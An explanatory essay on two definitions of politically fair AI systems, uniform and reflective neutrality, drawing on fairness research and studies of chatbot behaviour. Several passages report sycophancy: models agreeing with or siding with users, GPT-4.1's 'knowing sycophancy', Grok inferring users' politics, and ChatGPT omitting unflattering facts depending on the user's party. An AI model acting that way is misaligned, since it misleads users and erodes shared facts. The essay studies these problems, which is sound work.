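# Uniform and reflective neutrality: two definitions of a politically fair AI system

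## Where the two definitions come from

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the terms "uniform neutrality" and "reflective neutrality" for two definitions of political fairness in AI systems that answer people's questions. A system is uniformly neutral if it gives nearly identical answers to the same question whatever information it has about the user. It is reflectively neutral if each user gets a model, or a setting of one model, whose political lean matches their own.

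If a liberal and a conservative each ask a system "What are your opinions on gun control?", a question from Fisher and colleagues' paper, uniform neutrality requires that they get the same reply. That reply could set out the arguments on both sides, decline to give an opinion, or favour stricter laws. Under reflective neutrality, the liberal gets an answer that leans towards stricter laws and the conservative gets one that leans against them. An early version of the paper illustrates this with a drawing of a liberal and a conservative user, one reading the pros of gun control and the other the cons. The drawing for uniform neutrality uses a less contentious question, with users in Texas and California both learning that the election is on Tuesday. Because the drawings use different questions, they make the two standards look easier to reconcile than they are, when a system asked about gun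 control has to choose between them.

### How a system comes to answer different people differently

Systems of this kind run on large language models, which developers train in three stages, as Timoneda (2026) describes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. First, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across huge collections of text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. If given "What is the capital of France?" at this point, it is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers show it prompts paired with good replies, and it begins to answer. In the third, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates four to nine answers to a prompt and people rank them. The developer trains a separate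 model on the rankings to score answers, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

Timoneda reserves the word "system" for the whole product that people use: the model plus the system prompt (a set of standing instructions), filters and other machinery that developers add. The distinction between model and system matters because a developer can change how a system treats different users without retraining the model.

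If raters rank answers that agree with them higher, a model can learn to agree with whoever is asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they asked for it. Rankings may contribute less to sycophancy than people usually assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three public collections of human rankings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was the right response anyway.

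Information about the user had a clearer effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, the rate of inappropriate agreement (going along with a claim that called for correction) rose by about 7 points across 14 models. Commercial assistants routinely give models similar information. Users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, and a memory feature can add details from old conversations to a new question. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes developers inviting users to share their profiles, professions and values. The effect varies by model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were generally associated with more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, and context about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

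Metadata usually means the information a system has about a user apart from the question, such as location, stated party, saved memory or earlier conversation. Some metadata is openly political, but much of it only hints at the user's politics, so a model has to guess the rest from a stereotype of what such a person believes. Timoneda found that xAI's Grok adjusted its answers on gun control for users who had talked only about abortion.

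Political bias means favouring some political viewpoints over others, and Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as its absence. A system can be biased even before it has any metadata. The direction of its answers without metadata is its baseline lean, which is to the left for most well-known systems. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected ratings from 7,434 participants and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, while Grok's do not. The size of the lean depends on how it is measured. Timoneda cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda.

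These answers matter because they seem to influence people. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the Fisher paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), cites research in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes on gun control and climate action and affected budget decisions. The obvious remedy would be a system with no bias.

### Why full neutrality is out of reach

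Fisher and colleagues think that no such system can exist, partly for conceptual reasons. They argue that any response on a political topic takes some kind of position, and that even the aim of being neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which it puts ahead of others. Taking the middle of the spectrum doesn't avoid the problem, since moderate views are political too.

On the missing midpoint, they cite Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), a philosophy article about the state that gives a small numerical example. Suppose people want different amounts of some good, and too much is as unwelcome as too little. A wants −4 and B wants 6. The state can be neutral between them by supplying 1, which is 5 away from each. Then C joins them, wanting exactly 1. The average of the three wishes is still 1, but supplying 1 gives C exactly what C wants and leaves A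 and B as far off as before, and no number is equally distant from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by supplying something absurd, like 1,000. Nobody wants that amount, and it makes the distances more equal only in proportion. They become 1,004 for A, 994 for B and 999 for C, which are within about one per cent of each other, but the gap between the best served and the worst served grows from 5 to 10.

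The example assumes that everyone must receive the same amount. That is a fair assumption about a state with limited goods to divide, which is the situation Iwasa has in mind, but a chatbot's answers are not scarce. A chatbot can give A an answer at −4, B one at 6 and C one at 1. Reflective neutrality does roughly this, avoiding the midpoint problem by giving up on a common answer. Uniform neutrality does not solve the problem, because any number satisfies it as long as A, B and C all get the same one.

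Fisher and colleagues argue that silence does not solve the problem either, because inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa retells a story that the philosopher Joseph Raz borrowed from Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. He knows that if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. The story is a good argument for a slightly different conclusion. Raz and Iwasa take the father to be neutral but unfair, and conclude that neutrality and fairness are different things. Fisher and colleagues need the stronger claim that staying out is not neutral. Raz does argue for something like that. He says that whether withholding help counts as hindering someone depends on the baseline used, and he sees no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. How much this matters for AI surely varies with the case. A chatbot that will not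 discuss a ballot measure is one source among many, so its silence favours the stronger side far less than the father's does.

Neutrality is also hard to check, whether it is judged by consequences, some of which nobody can foresee, or by the developer's intentions, which nobody else can observe directly.

The rest of the case is technical. People write the training text and rank the answers, and their biases carry over into the model. Because a language model's output is partly random, a system that is neutral on average could still give a slanted answer on a given occasion. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, also concludes that the way developers train these models makes it impossible to remove political bias entirely. These obstacles differ from the missing midpoint, because better methods might reduce the bias a good deal. Fisher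 and colleagues themselves call removing it an unsolved research problem.

The paper looks for ways developers can still approximate neutrality, citing Raz's remark in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". On Iwasa's reading, however, Raz held that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between its citizens' ideas of the good life. One can reconcile the two positions by arguing that partial success is more plausible for a chatbot's answers, which are a much smaller matter than a whole political order. But calling one system closer to neutral than another still requires a baseline, and the techniques in the paper rely on different baselines.

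### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques and group them by scope. Four apply to a single output. A system can refuse to answer, or it can avoid the question, for instance by responding to a query about the right level of school spending with the ages of schoolchildren. It can also present all the reasonable viewpoints (reasonable pluralism), or give a slanted answer and label it as slanted (output transparency). Three techniques apply to a whole system, over many questions and users: uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality, and system transparency, in which the developer documents the system's biases. The eighth, neutrality through diversity, applies to the whole ecosystem of AI products and requires many systems with different leans to be available at once.

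The name "reflective" comes from counselling, where a therapist repeats a patient's thought back to stay neutral. The analogy makes the AI system sound a little more neutral than it is, because a system that lists the cons of gun control for a conservative user supplies new arguments for one side rather than just repeating what the user thinks.

Techniques from different levels can combine. For the gun control question, the paper's sample decision tree leads to reasonable pluralism, on the grounds that the common positions are few enough to summarise fairly. A system that gave everyone the same summary would also be uniformly neutral, but it would not be reflectively neutral, because its answer to the liberal user would be no more liberal than its answer to the conservative one.

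Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques by rating each on five criteria. Utility means that users get helpful information they can act on, and safety means that the technique avoids harming them or others. Clarity means being transparent and easy to interpret. Fairness means treating all viewpoints impartially, and user agency means that users can control and freely access the information they choose.

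| Technique | Level | Utility | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Output | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Output | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Uniform neutrality** | System | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Reflective neutrality** | System | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
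| System transparency | System | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Ecosystem | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Uniform neutrality does best, passing four criteria while every other technique passes three. It fails only on user agency, because a system that ignores metadata gives a generic answer even to someone who wants a personal one, such as a recommendation of which candidate to vote for. Reflective neutrality passes on user agency but fails on safety and fairness. The safety concern is that mirroring users may reinforce their biases and reduce their exposure to opposing views.

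Fisher and colleagues mark each technique in the table as providing either safety or user agency, meaning control over the slant of what users read, but not both. Choosing between the two standards therefore largely means deciding whether to protect people from one-sided information or let them have it.

It is harder to accept that uniform neutrality passes on fairness. Fairness here means impartiality between viewpoints, and uniform neutrality only secures equal treatment of users. Fisher and colleagues concede that a uniformly neutral system may still give biased answers. A system that gave every user the same strongly liberal answer on gun control would be uniformly neutral, but a conservative would have good reason to call it unfair. Reflective neutrality has a stranger problem, because it fails the criterion that the paper uses to judge how close an approach comes to true neutrality.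 It can count as an approximation only if neutrality means something else, such as not pushing users away from the views they already hold.

The ratings are judgements and are not based on experiments, though later writers have sometimes treated them as measurements. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, usefully point out that the eight techniques work as rival measures of one concept, and that no single system can satisfy all of them at once. But they also write that refusal achieved "100% safety scores" in Fisher and colleagues' evaluation, which contains no safety scores. The figure seems to be the share of harmful questions that GPT-4o refused.

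Fisher and colleagues measured which output-level techniques models use for different kinds of question. They tested ten models, all now superseded, on voting questions from official US websites, statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, harmful requests, political opinion questions and conspiracy theories. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o gave a pluralist answer 99.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 69.1 percent of the time and took a side without saying so another 20.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and a check by two human annotators on a small sample found 75 percent agreement, so small differences between models mean little.

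None of this tests uniform or reflective neutrality, which requires asking the same question on behalf of different users and comparing the answers. The paper comes closest when it puts "U.S. Republican" or "U.S. Democrat" in front of opinion questions, but that prefix set the viewpoint the model was to answer from and gave it no information about the person asking. Other researchers have run experiments that do vary the user, including Timoneda's recent audit of six systems.

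## What uniform neutrality requires

Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality with a short formula:

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

M is the system, x is the user's question and M(x) is the answer. K and L are two different sets of metadata, and the vertical bar means "given", so the formula compares the system's answers to the same question when it has K and when it has L. K might be a saved memory that the user volunteers for Democratic campaigns, and L a memory that the user volunteers for Republican ones. The sign ≈ means "approximately equal", and it causes most of the difficulty because Fisher and colleagues do not specify how to measure the difference between two answers or how small it has to be.

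The formula needs two additions before anyone can apply it. First, it has to hold for every question and every pair of metadata sets that matters. Fisher and colleagues state it for only two sets, but a system that treats Texans and Californians alike could still treat churchgoers and atheists differently. Second, because a language model's output is partly random, M(x|K) has to stand for all the answers the system might give and the probability of each, rather than a single text.

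### Sameness across users and across topics

Fisher and colleagues add that K and L could contain information about the user or about a political topic. This combines two requirements that are better kept separate. Their example for users is the question "Where can I register to vote?", which should get an informative answer in both liberal and conservative states. Their example for topics is that a system should express a similar sentiment whether it is asked "How do you feel about Trump?" or the same question about Obama.

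The Trump example does not really fit the formula, because the politician's name is part of the question and swapping it changes x, not the metadata. "Approximately equal" also has to mean something looser here, because accurate answers about two presidents contain different facts and can match only in features such as tone, length and willingness to answer. It isn't obvious that even tone should match, since the two men have different records and equal warmth towards both is a judgement about those records.

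Treating users the same and treating topics evenly are separate requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. A system that praises Obama and criticises Trump to everybody meets only the first. A system meets only the second if it is warm about both men to users who trust politicians and cold about both to users who don't. The term "uniform neutrality" is best kept for the first requirement, and the second can be called topic symmetry.

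The incident that inspired the voting example shows how easily people confuse them. On US election day, 5 November 2024, typing "where can I vote for Harris" into Google brought up an interactive map for finding a polling place, but typing "where can I vote for Trump" did not. A post on X presented this as favouritism, Elon Musk reshared it, and according to DW's *Fact Check* (2024) it received 36 million views. FactCheck.org explained in *Google’s ‘Where to Vote’ Search Result Reflects Quirk of Candidate Surname* (2024) that the map appeared because Harris is also the name of a county in Texas. The names Jones, Davis and Franklin also triggered it, as did Vance, which is the name of a county in North Carolina. Searching "where can I vote" without a candidate's name brought up the map too, but using Harris's first name did not.

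The difference depended on the wording of the query, not on who was asking. A Trump supporter who typed "Harris" would also have seen the map, so the incident was a failure of topic symmetry. Fisher and colleagues made it a case about users by moving it to liberal and conservative states. In practice the two kinds of case overlap, because most people who search for where to vote for Harris presumably mean to vote for her. The Express Tribune's *Google clarifies Election Day search issue showing Voting Maps for Harris* (2024) mentions a similar earlier complaint about Amazon's Alexa, which had answered questions about voting for Trump and for Harris differently.

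After Google's repair, DW found that the Harris query returned news articles, just as the Trump query had. Google made the two queries equal by removing the map from the Harris results, which satisfies topic symmetry but does not help anyone find a polling place.

### Four related definitions of fairness

Machine learning researchers had worked on a similar problem for years, mostly for decisions about things like loans and insurance. They call a characteristic that should not affect the decision a protected attribute. For a system that answers political questions, the protected attribute would be the user's politics.

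The simplest definition is fairness through unawareness, under which an algorithm is fair if it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, adapts this to language models by requiring the same output with or without the attribute in the input. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues explain why this is not enough in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that ignores race will overcharge them, and in a simple linear model it could correct this by taking race into account.

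*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls such proxies redundant encodings and points out that months of online activity can reveal a trait the user never entered. The problem is worse for chatbots, whose input is mostly free text. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) describes unawareness as "impossible by design" for language models and cites evidence that these models can easily guess personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles. Uniform neutrality avoids part of this problem because it restricts a system's answers, not its inputs. A system can receive a user's party as input and still be uniformly neutral if that information doesn't change its answers.

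Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. For any two people u and v, they require

D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v)

Here M(u) is the distribution of outcomes for person u, D measures how far apart two distributions are, and d measures how different two people are for the task in question. Uniform neutrality is the strict case where d is zero, or some small tolerance, for any two people who ask the same question. Dwork and colleagues thought a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply d, and they wanted it to be public. In the political case, most of the disagreement is about how to set d. Someone who thinks liberals and conservatives need different answers about gun control would set a large d between them, and would not consider it unfair for a system to mirror its users' views.

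Counterfactual fairness, the definition that Kusner and colleagues favour, asks what would have happened to the same person if the protected attribute had been different:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the algorithm's output, and y is any value it could take. A is the protected attribute, with actual value a and alternative value a′. X is everything else the algorithm can observe about the person, and U is the set of unobserved background factors. The arrow means setting A to a value and letting everything A causes change with it.

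That last step makes counterfactual fairness a much stronger demand than uniform neutrality. Suppose a liberal user asks about "gun safety laws". If she had been conservative, she might have asked about "gun rights" or not asked at all. Counterfactual fairness compares the answer she gets with the one she would have got as a conservative, including any change in her wording, whereas uniform neutrality's condition, M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), keeps the question fixed. Kusner and colleagues prove that an algorithm is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute does not cause. People's politics partly cause their questions, so a chatbot that met this condition would have to answer without reading them. Kusner and colleagues also mention weaker versions that let the attribute affect the output through some causal paths but not others. Uniform neutrality is close to one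 of these, since it lets a user's politics affect the answer through the question but not through metadata.

The closest thing to a working test is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier work had looked at people whom an algorithm ranks or screens. The team took the first message from real ChatGPT conversations, generated new answers with different names stored for the user, and had GPT-4o judge whether the differences between the answers fitted a harmful stereotype about gender or race.

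With this method, chance differences can look like stereotyping. Suppose a chatbot proposes education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. A quarter of all pairs will then show education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the second rate from the first, so that a chatbot that ignores names scores zero. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they found no significant difference in the quality of answers.

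These figures concern names rather than party labels, and they don't measure political answers. But the design is easy to adapt by replacing the stored name with a stored political affiliation.

### What "approximately equal" leaves open

Anyone who adopts uniform neutrality has to decide which metadata it covers. Taken literally, the formula covers all metadata, which would make some answers useless. Polling places depend on where people live, so a system that ignored location could only refer voters to a national website. Eloundou and colleagues also think it reasonable for a chatbot to use a stored name to address the user or fill in a form. A workable standard needs to list the metadata that must not affect political answers, with exceptions where a correct answer depends on them. Location would be allowed for questions about voting procedure but not for questions about gun control, where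 it is mainly a clue to how the user votes.

Metadata that users supply on purpose are harder to classify. A user whose custom instructions ask for conservative commentary has made a request, and a strictly uniform system would disregard it. How the system receives information can also matter. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's stereotype ratings were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's Memory feature as when it came from custom instructions. A developer who tests one route therefore can't assume the others perform as well.

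The next decision is what to compare. Requiring identical wording would be too strict, because the system varies its wording anyway. A looser test could compare the stance of the answers, the facts they include, or whether the system answers at all, and these comparisons can give different results. For example, two answers might take the same stance by presenting the arguments for and against stricter gun laws, but include different facts, with one citing homicide figures and the other citing cases of self-defence. The survey on bias and fairness makes this choice explicit in its definition of invariance, which requires outputs to be identical under a stated metric ψ and lets whoever applies the definition choose ψ.

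An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose an auditor puts the gun control question to a system many times, half the time with a memory that the user is a Democrat and half the time with a memory that the user is a Republican. The auditor sorts the answers into four kinds and gets these shares:

| Kind of answer | Democratic memory (K) | Republican memory (L) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
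| Favours stricter laws | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Presents both sides | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Opposes stricter laws | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Declines to answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

One common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps:

D = ½ (0.20 + 0.00 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. A value of 0.20 means that one in five of one user's answers would have to change kind for the two users to face the same odds. Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure based on the largest ratio between the two columns. Here that ratio is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, because the Republican is four times as likely to get an answer that opposes stricter laws. The distance is the natural logarithm of the ratio, about 1.39. This measure is more sensitive than total variation to differences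 in rare answers. If one user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an abusive answer and the other a 1 in 100 chance, this would add less than 0.01 to the total variation distance, but the ratio would be 10.

The auditor could instead record only whether the system answers. The shares would then be 0.95 and 0.90, and the distance would fall to 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.10, the system passes on willingness to answer and fails on stance, although its behaviour is the same in both cases. Merging categories never increases the distance, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to prefer broader categories.

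Single answers are a poor test of uniform neutrality. In the example, two users who both had the Democratic memory would get different kinds of answers about 55 percent of the time (1 − 0.30² − 0.60² − 0.05² − 0.05² = 0.545), even though the distance between their distributions would be zero. Screenshots of a chatbot giving two people different answers are therefore weak evidence that it violates uniform neutrality.

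The definition doesn't imply any particular tolerance. Eloundou and colleagues point out that with hundreds of millions of users, even differences too subtle for any user to notice could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate. Anyone setting a tolerance also has to decide whether it applies to the average gap over many questions or to the largest one. If the system above had a distance of 0.20 on gun control and zero on nine other questions, its average gap would be 0.02 and its largest 0.20.

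Averages can hide bias that is concentrated in some kinds of conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful gender stereotypes was above 2 percent when users asked it to write a story, far higher than its rate over random chats. Most conversations with chatbots have nothing to do with politics, so an average over all of them would hide almost any political bias. Averages that take direction into account are even less reliable, because a shift towards the user on one question can cancel a shift away on another. Measuring the worst case is closer to the standard, under which no user gets a different answer because of their politics. But a large gap on one question out of hundreds may be due to chance, so an auditor would need to repeat the question before drawing a conclusion.

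### How to build a uniform system

The most direct method is for the developer to withhold metadata, such as saved memories and profiles, before the question reaches the model, so that it cannot affect the answer. The model then also loses the metadata's useful functions, including helping it find the right polling place. Removing only the political parts is more attractive but less dependable, because a model can infer a user's politics from what remains, as Grok did in Timoneda's audit. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* adds that deleting personal attributes from text can distort the text or make it incoherent.

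Developers can also leave the metadata in and tell the model to ignore it. OpenAI did something like this with custom instructions. The message containing the user's profile described it as irrelevant to 99 percent of requests and told the model to acknowledge it only when a request was directly related.

Instructions of this sort do not reliably produce uniform answers. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and a blind version that mentioned neither. They then measured how far the log-odds of "yes" in each version differed from those in the blind version.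 The average difference was 1.34 for Qwen, which changes the odds by a factor of nearly 4 in either direction, and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. When the prompt told the models to answer as they would have without knowing the person's race and gender, the average difference grew to 5.46 for Qwen and 9.24 for GPT-4.1.

The instructions somewhat reduced the models' tendency to favour particular groups, but they also moved the answers further from what the models would have said without the information, often towards "yes" for everyone. In a second experiment, on 60 personal disputes such as a quarrel between flatmates over the washing-up, both models sided with whichever party was the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user instead.

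A more thorough approach is to train the model to keep its answers the same when irrelevant information changes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to respond the same way to a plain prompt and to a version with an irrelevant cue added, such as a leading question. The training can target the text of the answer or the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs a multiple-choice exam question with the same question plus a statement in which the user promotes a wrong option. A political version would use the gun control question with and without a user profile.

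Exam questions have known right answers, but on gun control the target of consistency training would be the model's own baseline lean. If that baseline leaned left, the training would extend it to conservative users who had previously got answers closer to their own views. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes another difficulty. A uniform system needs selectivity, because it should use a person's location to find their polling place but ignore it when discussing gun control. The training could also backfire. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an experiment in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models that researchers had built for controlled study.

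Alternatively, a developer can treat the gap between answers as a cost during training. Fisher and colleagues suggest borrowing loss functions from fairness research, which reward accuracy and uniformity together. In its simplest form the quantity to minimise would be

loss = task error + λ · D(M(x|K), M(x|L))

where D is a distance like the one in the worked example and λ sets how much helpfulness the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Unlike training on the model's own plain answers, this penalty does not fix what the common answer should be. The answers for K and L could meet at the baseline, at either user's position, or at a refusal. Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias at all, and a large λ pushes a model in that direction unless the task error punishes unhelpful answers heavily enough.

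Christian and Mazor propose self-blinding, which needs no training. They gave each model a tool for sending prompts to a fresh copy of itself. The model removes the biasing details, sends the rest to the copy, and reads the copy's answer before replying to the user. When the researchers supplied answers from correctly blinded copies, the loan-type decisions no longer significantly favoured any group. In the disputes, Qwen adopted the blind verdict in 85 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79 percent, which reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 adopted the verdict more often when it favoured the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent), which Christian and Mazor interpret as knowing sycophancy. The method also leaves a written record of each time the model departed from its blind copy's answer, which an auditor could inspect.

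The models were much worse at blinding themselves. They rarely used the tool in the disputes, and when they did, they often left out information that the copy needed. A developer would do better to make the blind call automatic. Passing on the copy's answer unchanged would be equivalent to withholding the metadata, so the method is most useful for requests that need the metadata in only some parts. A user might ask where to vote and whether a gun measure on the ballot is a good idea. The main model could use the user's address to find the polling place and rely on the blind copy for the gun measure. The extra call takes more computing and makes users wait longer, and Christian and Mazor did not test the method on political questions.

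### Slanted sameness and the wording of questions

Even a perfect version of any of these methods would not determine what the shared answer should be. A system that favoured stricter gun laws 90 percent of the time for both the Democrat and the Republican would have a distance of zero. The system in the worked example presents both sides most of the time but fails with a distance of 0.20. Dwork and colleagues note that treating everyone identically also always satisfies their condition, and they use a separate measure of usefulness to choose among fair systems. A chatbot's developer makes that choice, deliberately or through the training data.

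Topic symmetry can catch some of this slant. One could ask the system for an essay in favour of stricter laws and another against them, and compare their quality. But this works only for questions that have an opposite, and many, such as "What causes poverty?", have no obvious one. The formula also cannot settle whether an identical but slanted answer counts as fair treatment.

The other limit is that the formula only compares answers to the same prompt, x. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) points out that users signal their politics through their vocabulary and assumptions as well as through what they reveal about themselves. One person asks about "undocumented migrants" and another about "illegal immigrants", and in the paper's experiments a change of terms like this sometimes reversed the side a model took. A system could satisfy M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L) for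 both phrasings and still give liberals and conservatives different answers, because they rarely type the same x. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their study also could not detect bias that arises from differences in how groups write or what they write about.

A developer can delete a saved memory but not the user's question, even when its wording reveals the user's views. The closest alternative is to extend the standard to pairs of questions that mean the same thing, so that M(x|K) ≈ M(x′|L) whenever x′ is a rewording of x. The position paper on self-consistency similarly defines sycophancy as a change in the model's answer between two prompts that mean the same thing but reveal different preferences. Equivalence is easy to judge for exam questions, but in politics the choice of words is often part of the dispute. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their paired terms are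 not always strict synonyms. A system that rewrote "illegal immigrants" as "undocumented migrants" before answering would give both users the same reply, but it would be adopting one side's vocabulary.

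## What reflective neutrality requires

A developer who adopts reflective neutrality does not have to choose between "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", because each user can get an answer in their own side's vocabulary. But the system then has to know which side that is. Fisher and colleagues define the standard in one line:

∀ U_j, use M_j

The symbol ∀ means "for every", U_j is a user with political bias j, and M_j is a model with the same bias. Fisher and colleagues describe reflective neutrality as centred on the user rather than the community.

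The formula for reflective neutrality only determines which model to use. Unlike the formula for uniform neutrality, it doesn't include the question or the answer. To test for reflective neutrality, an auditor has to measure the politics of both the user and the model, and the definition gives no method for either. An auditor can test for uniform neutrality by comparing answers, without knowing what any user believes.

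### Reflecting a view and sharing it

Fisher and colleagues take the name from "reflective phrasing", a practice in which therapists repeat their patients' thoughts, and cite *Reflective practice in the art and science of counselling* (Taylor, 2020). Taylor's article reviews how counsellors think over their own work, for example in journals or with a supervisor, and does not describe this practice. Their description fits reflective listening, which the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed from the 1940s.

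Arnold (2014), in *Behind the Mirror*, traces how Rogers's account of reflection changed. In a 1946 book for people counselling returned servicemen, a client finds his wife inconsiderate, and the suggested reply is "You feel that she is pretty selfish." The words "You feel" attribute the opinion to the client, and the therapist is supposed to show neither approval nor disapproval. Rogers later advised therapists to offer such reflections tentatively, as attempts to see things from the client's point of view.

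A chatbot that followed Rogers would tell a conservative user, "You feel that stricter gun laws would punish responsible owners." A chatbot that used M_j would say in its own voice that stricter laws would punish responsible owners. Only the first chatbot is neutral in the therapist's sense. It could also satisfy uniform neutrality by restating every user's opinion in the same way, but it would offer little help to someone who wanted to know whether the laws work.

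A psychology textbook from Macmillan mentions critics who asked whether therapists can reflect anything without selecting and interpreting it, and Rogers conceded that nobody can be totally nondirective. A model that writes several paragraphs based on a party label has to select and interpret far more than a therapist does.

### What has to match

Reflective neutrality represents a person's politics as a single value, j, which does not suit everyone. Suppose a user supports both abortion rights and gun rights. On a scale from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), she might be at −2 on abortion and 2 on guns, which averages 0. A model with a bias of 0 would give her centrist answers on both issues and miss her position by 2 points each time. Matching her issue by issue would work better, but it takes much more information. Even with only three possible positions on each of ten issues,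 there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

Fisher and colleagues describe systems along more than one dimension. They propose a "political nutrition label" for AI products that could separate economic from social ideology, or show whether a system is for or against the establishment. They don't suggest describing users this way.

The model's position is no easier to pin down. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, the beginnings of 84 sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The version trained with human feedback completed the political ones with balanced summaries. Studies that find a left-wing lean typically use questionnaires on which the model must agree or disagree, and Tam suggests that the lean may come from the format, which rules out a balanced answer. (Stray found a liberal lean using people's ratings of the answers,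 so the format is probably not the whole explanation.)

Tam also measured the model's politics from its activations, using a direction that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The model scored as slightly Republican on this measure, mostly because of a constant offset unrelated to policy. A language model can therefore seem left-wing, balanced or slightly right-wing depending on the test. A developer who wants to match users with models needs to measure users and models in the same way, preferably with the kind of open-ended questions people actually ask.

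People's views also shift. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, are careful not to assume that a personalised model gives users what they would endorse on reflection. Someone who has just read an infuriating news story may be further to the right that evening than she would describe herself a week later, and the definition does not specify which position counts as hers.

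The next gap concerns which parts of an answer should match. An answer about gun control can include facts, such as the number of shootings. It can also emphasise some facts over others, weigh values such as safety and liberty, and recommend how to vote. A 2023 experiment with ChatGPT-3.5 shows how much emphasis can change an answer. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich told the model only that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked for information about politicians and news outlets, 100 times for each party. On average, the answers were more positive about politicians from the user's own party. The most positive answer about Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out his impeachments, while the most negative, written for a Democrat, included both. These were the extremes out of 200 answers, so a typical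 pair would differ less. But the model could leave out the impeachments without stating anything false.

If a system matches only its values and recommendations to each user, its users still share a common set of facts. Matching emphasis begins to weaken that common ground, and matching facts would mean telling some people falsehoods. The formula makes no exception for settled questions, so on a literal reading a user who denies that the climate is warming should get a model that denies it too. A workable version of the standard would match values and recommendations on contested questions and keep the facts the same for everyone. Emphasis is harder, because no answer can include every fact. For each topic, a developer could list a few facts that every version must include, though people would argue about the list.

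### Declared and inferred views

A declared view is one that the user has told the system to work from, for instance through a custom instruction asking for answers from a conservative viewpoint. An inferred view is one that the system guesses from other signals. Users can reveal their politics without declaring a view. A user who asks for help with a Republican campaign leaflet has revealed her party, but she hasn't asked for Republican answers about gun control. A system that gives her those answers has guessed both that she agrees with her party about guns and that she wants to hear its position.

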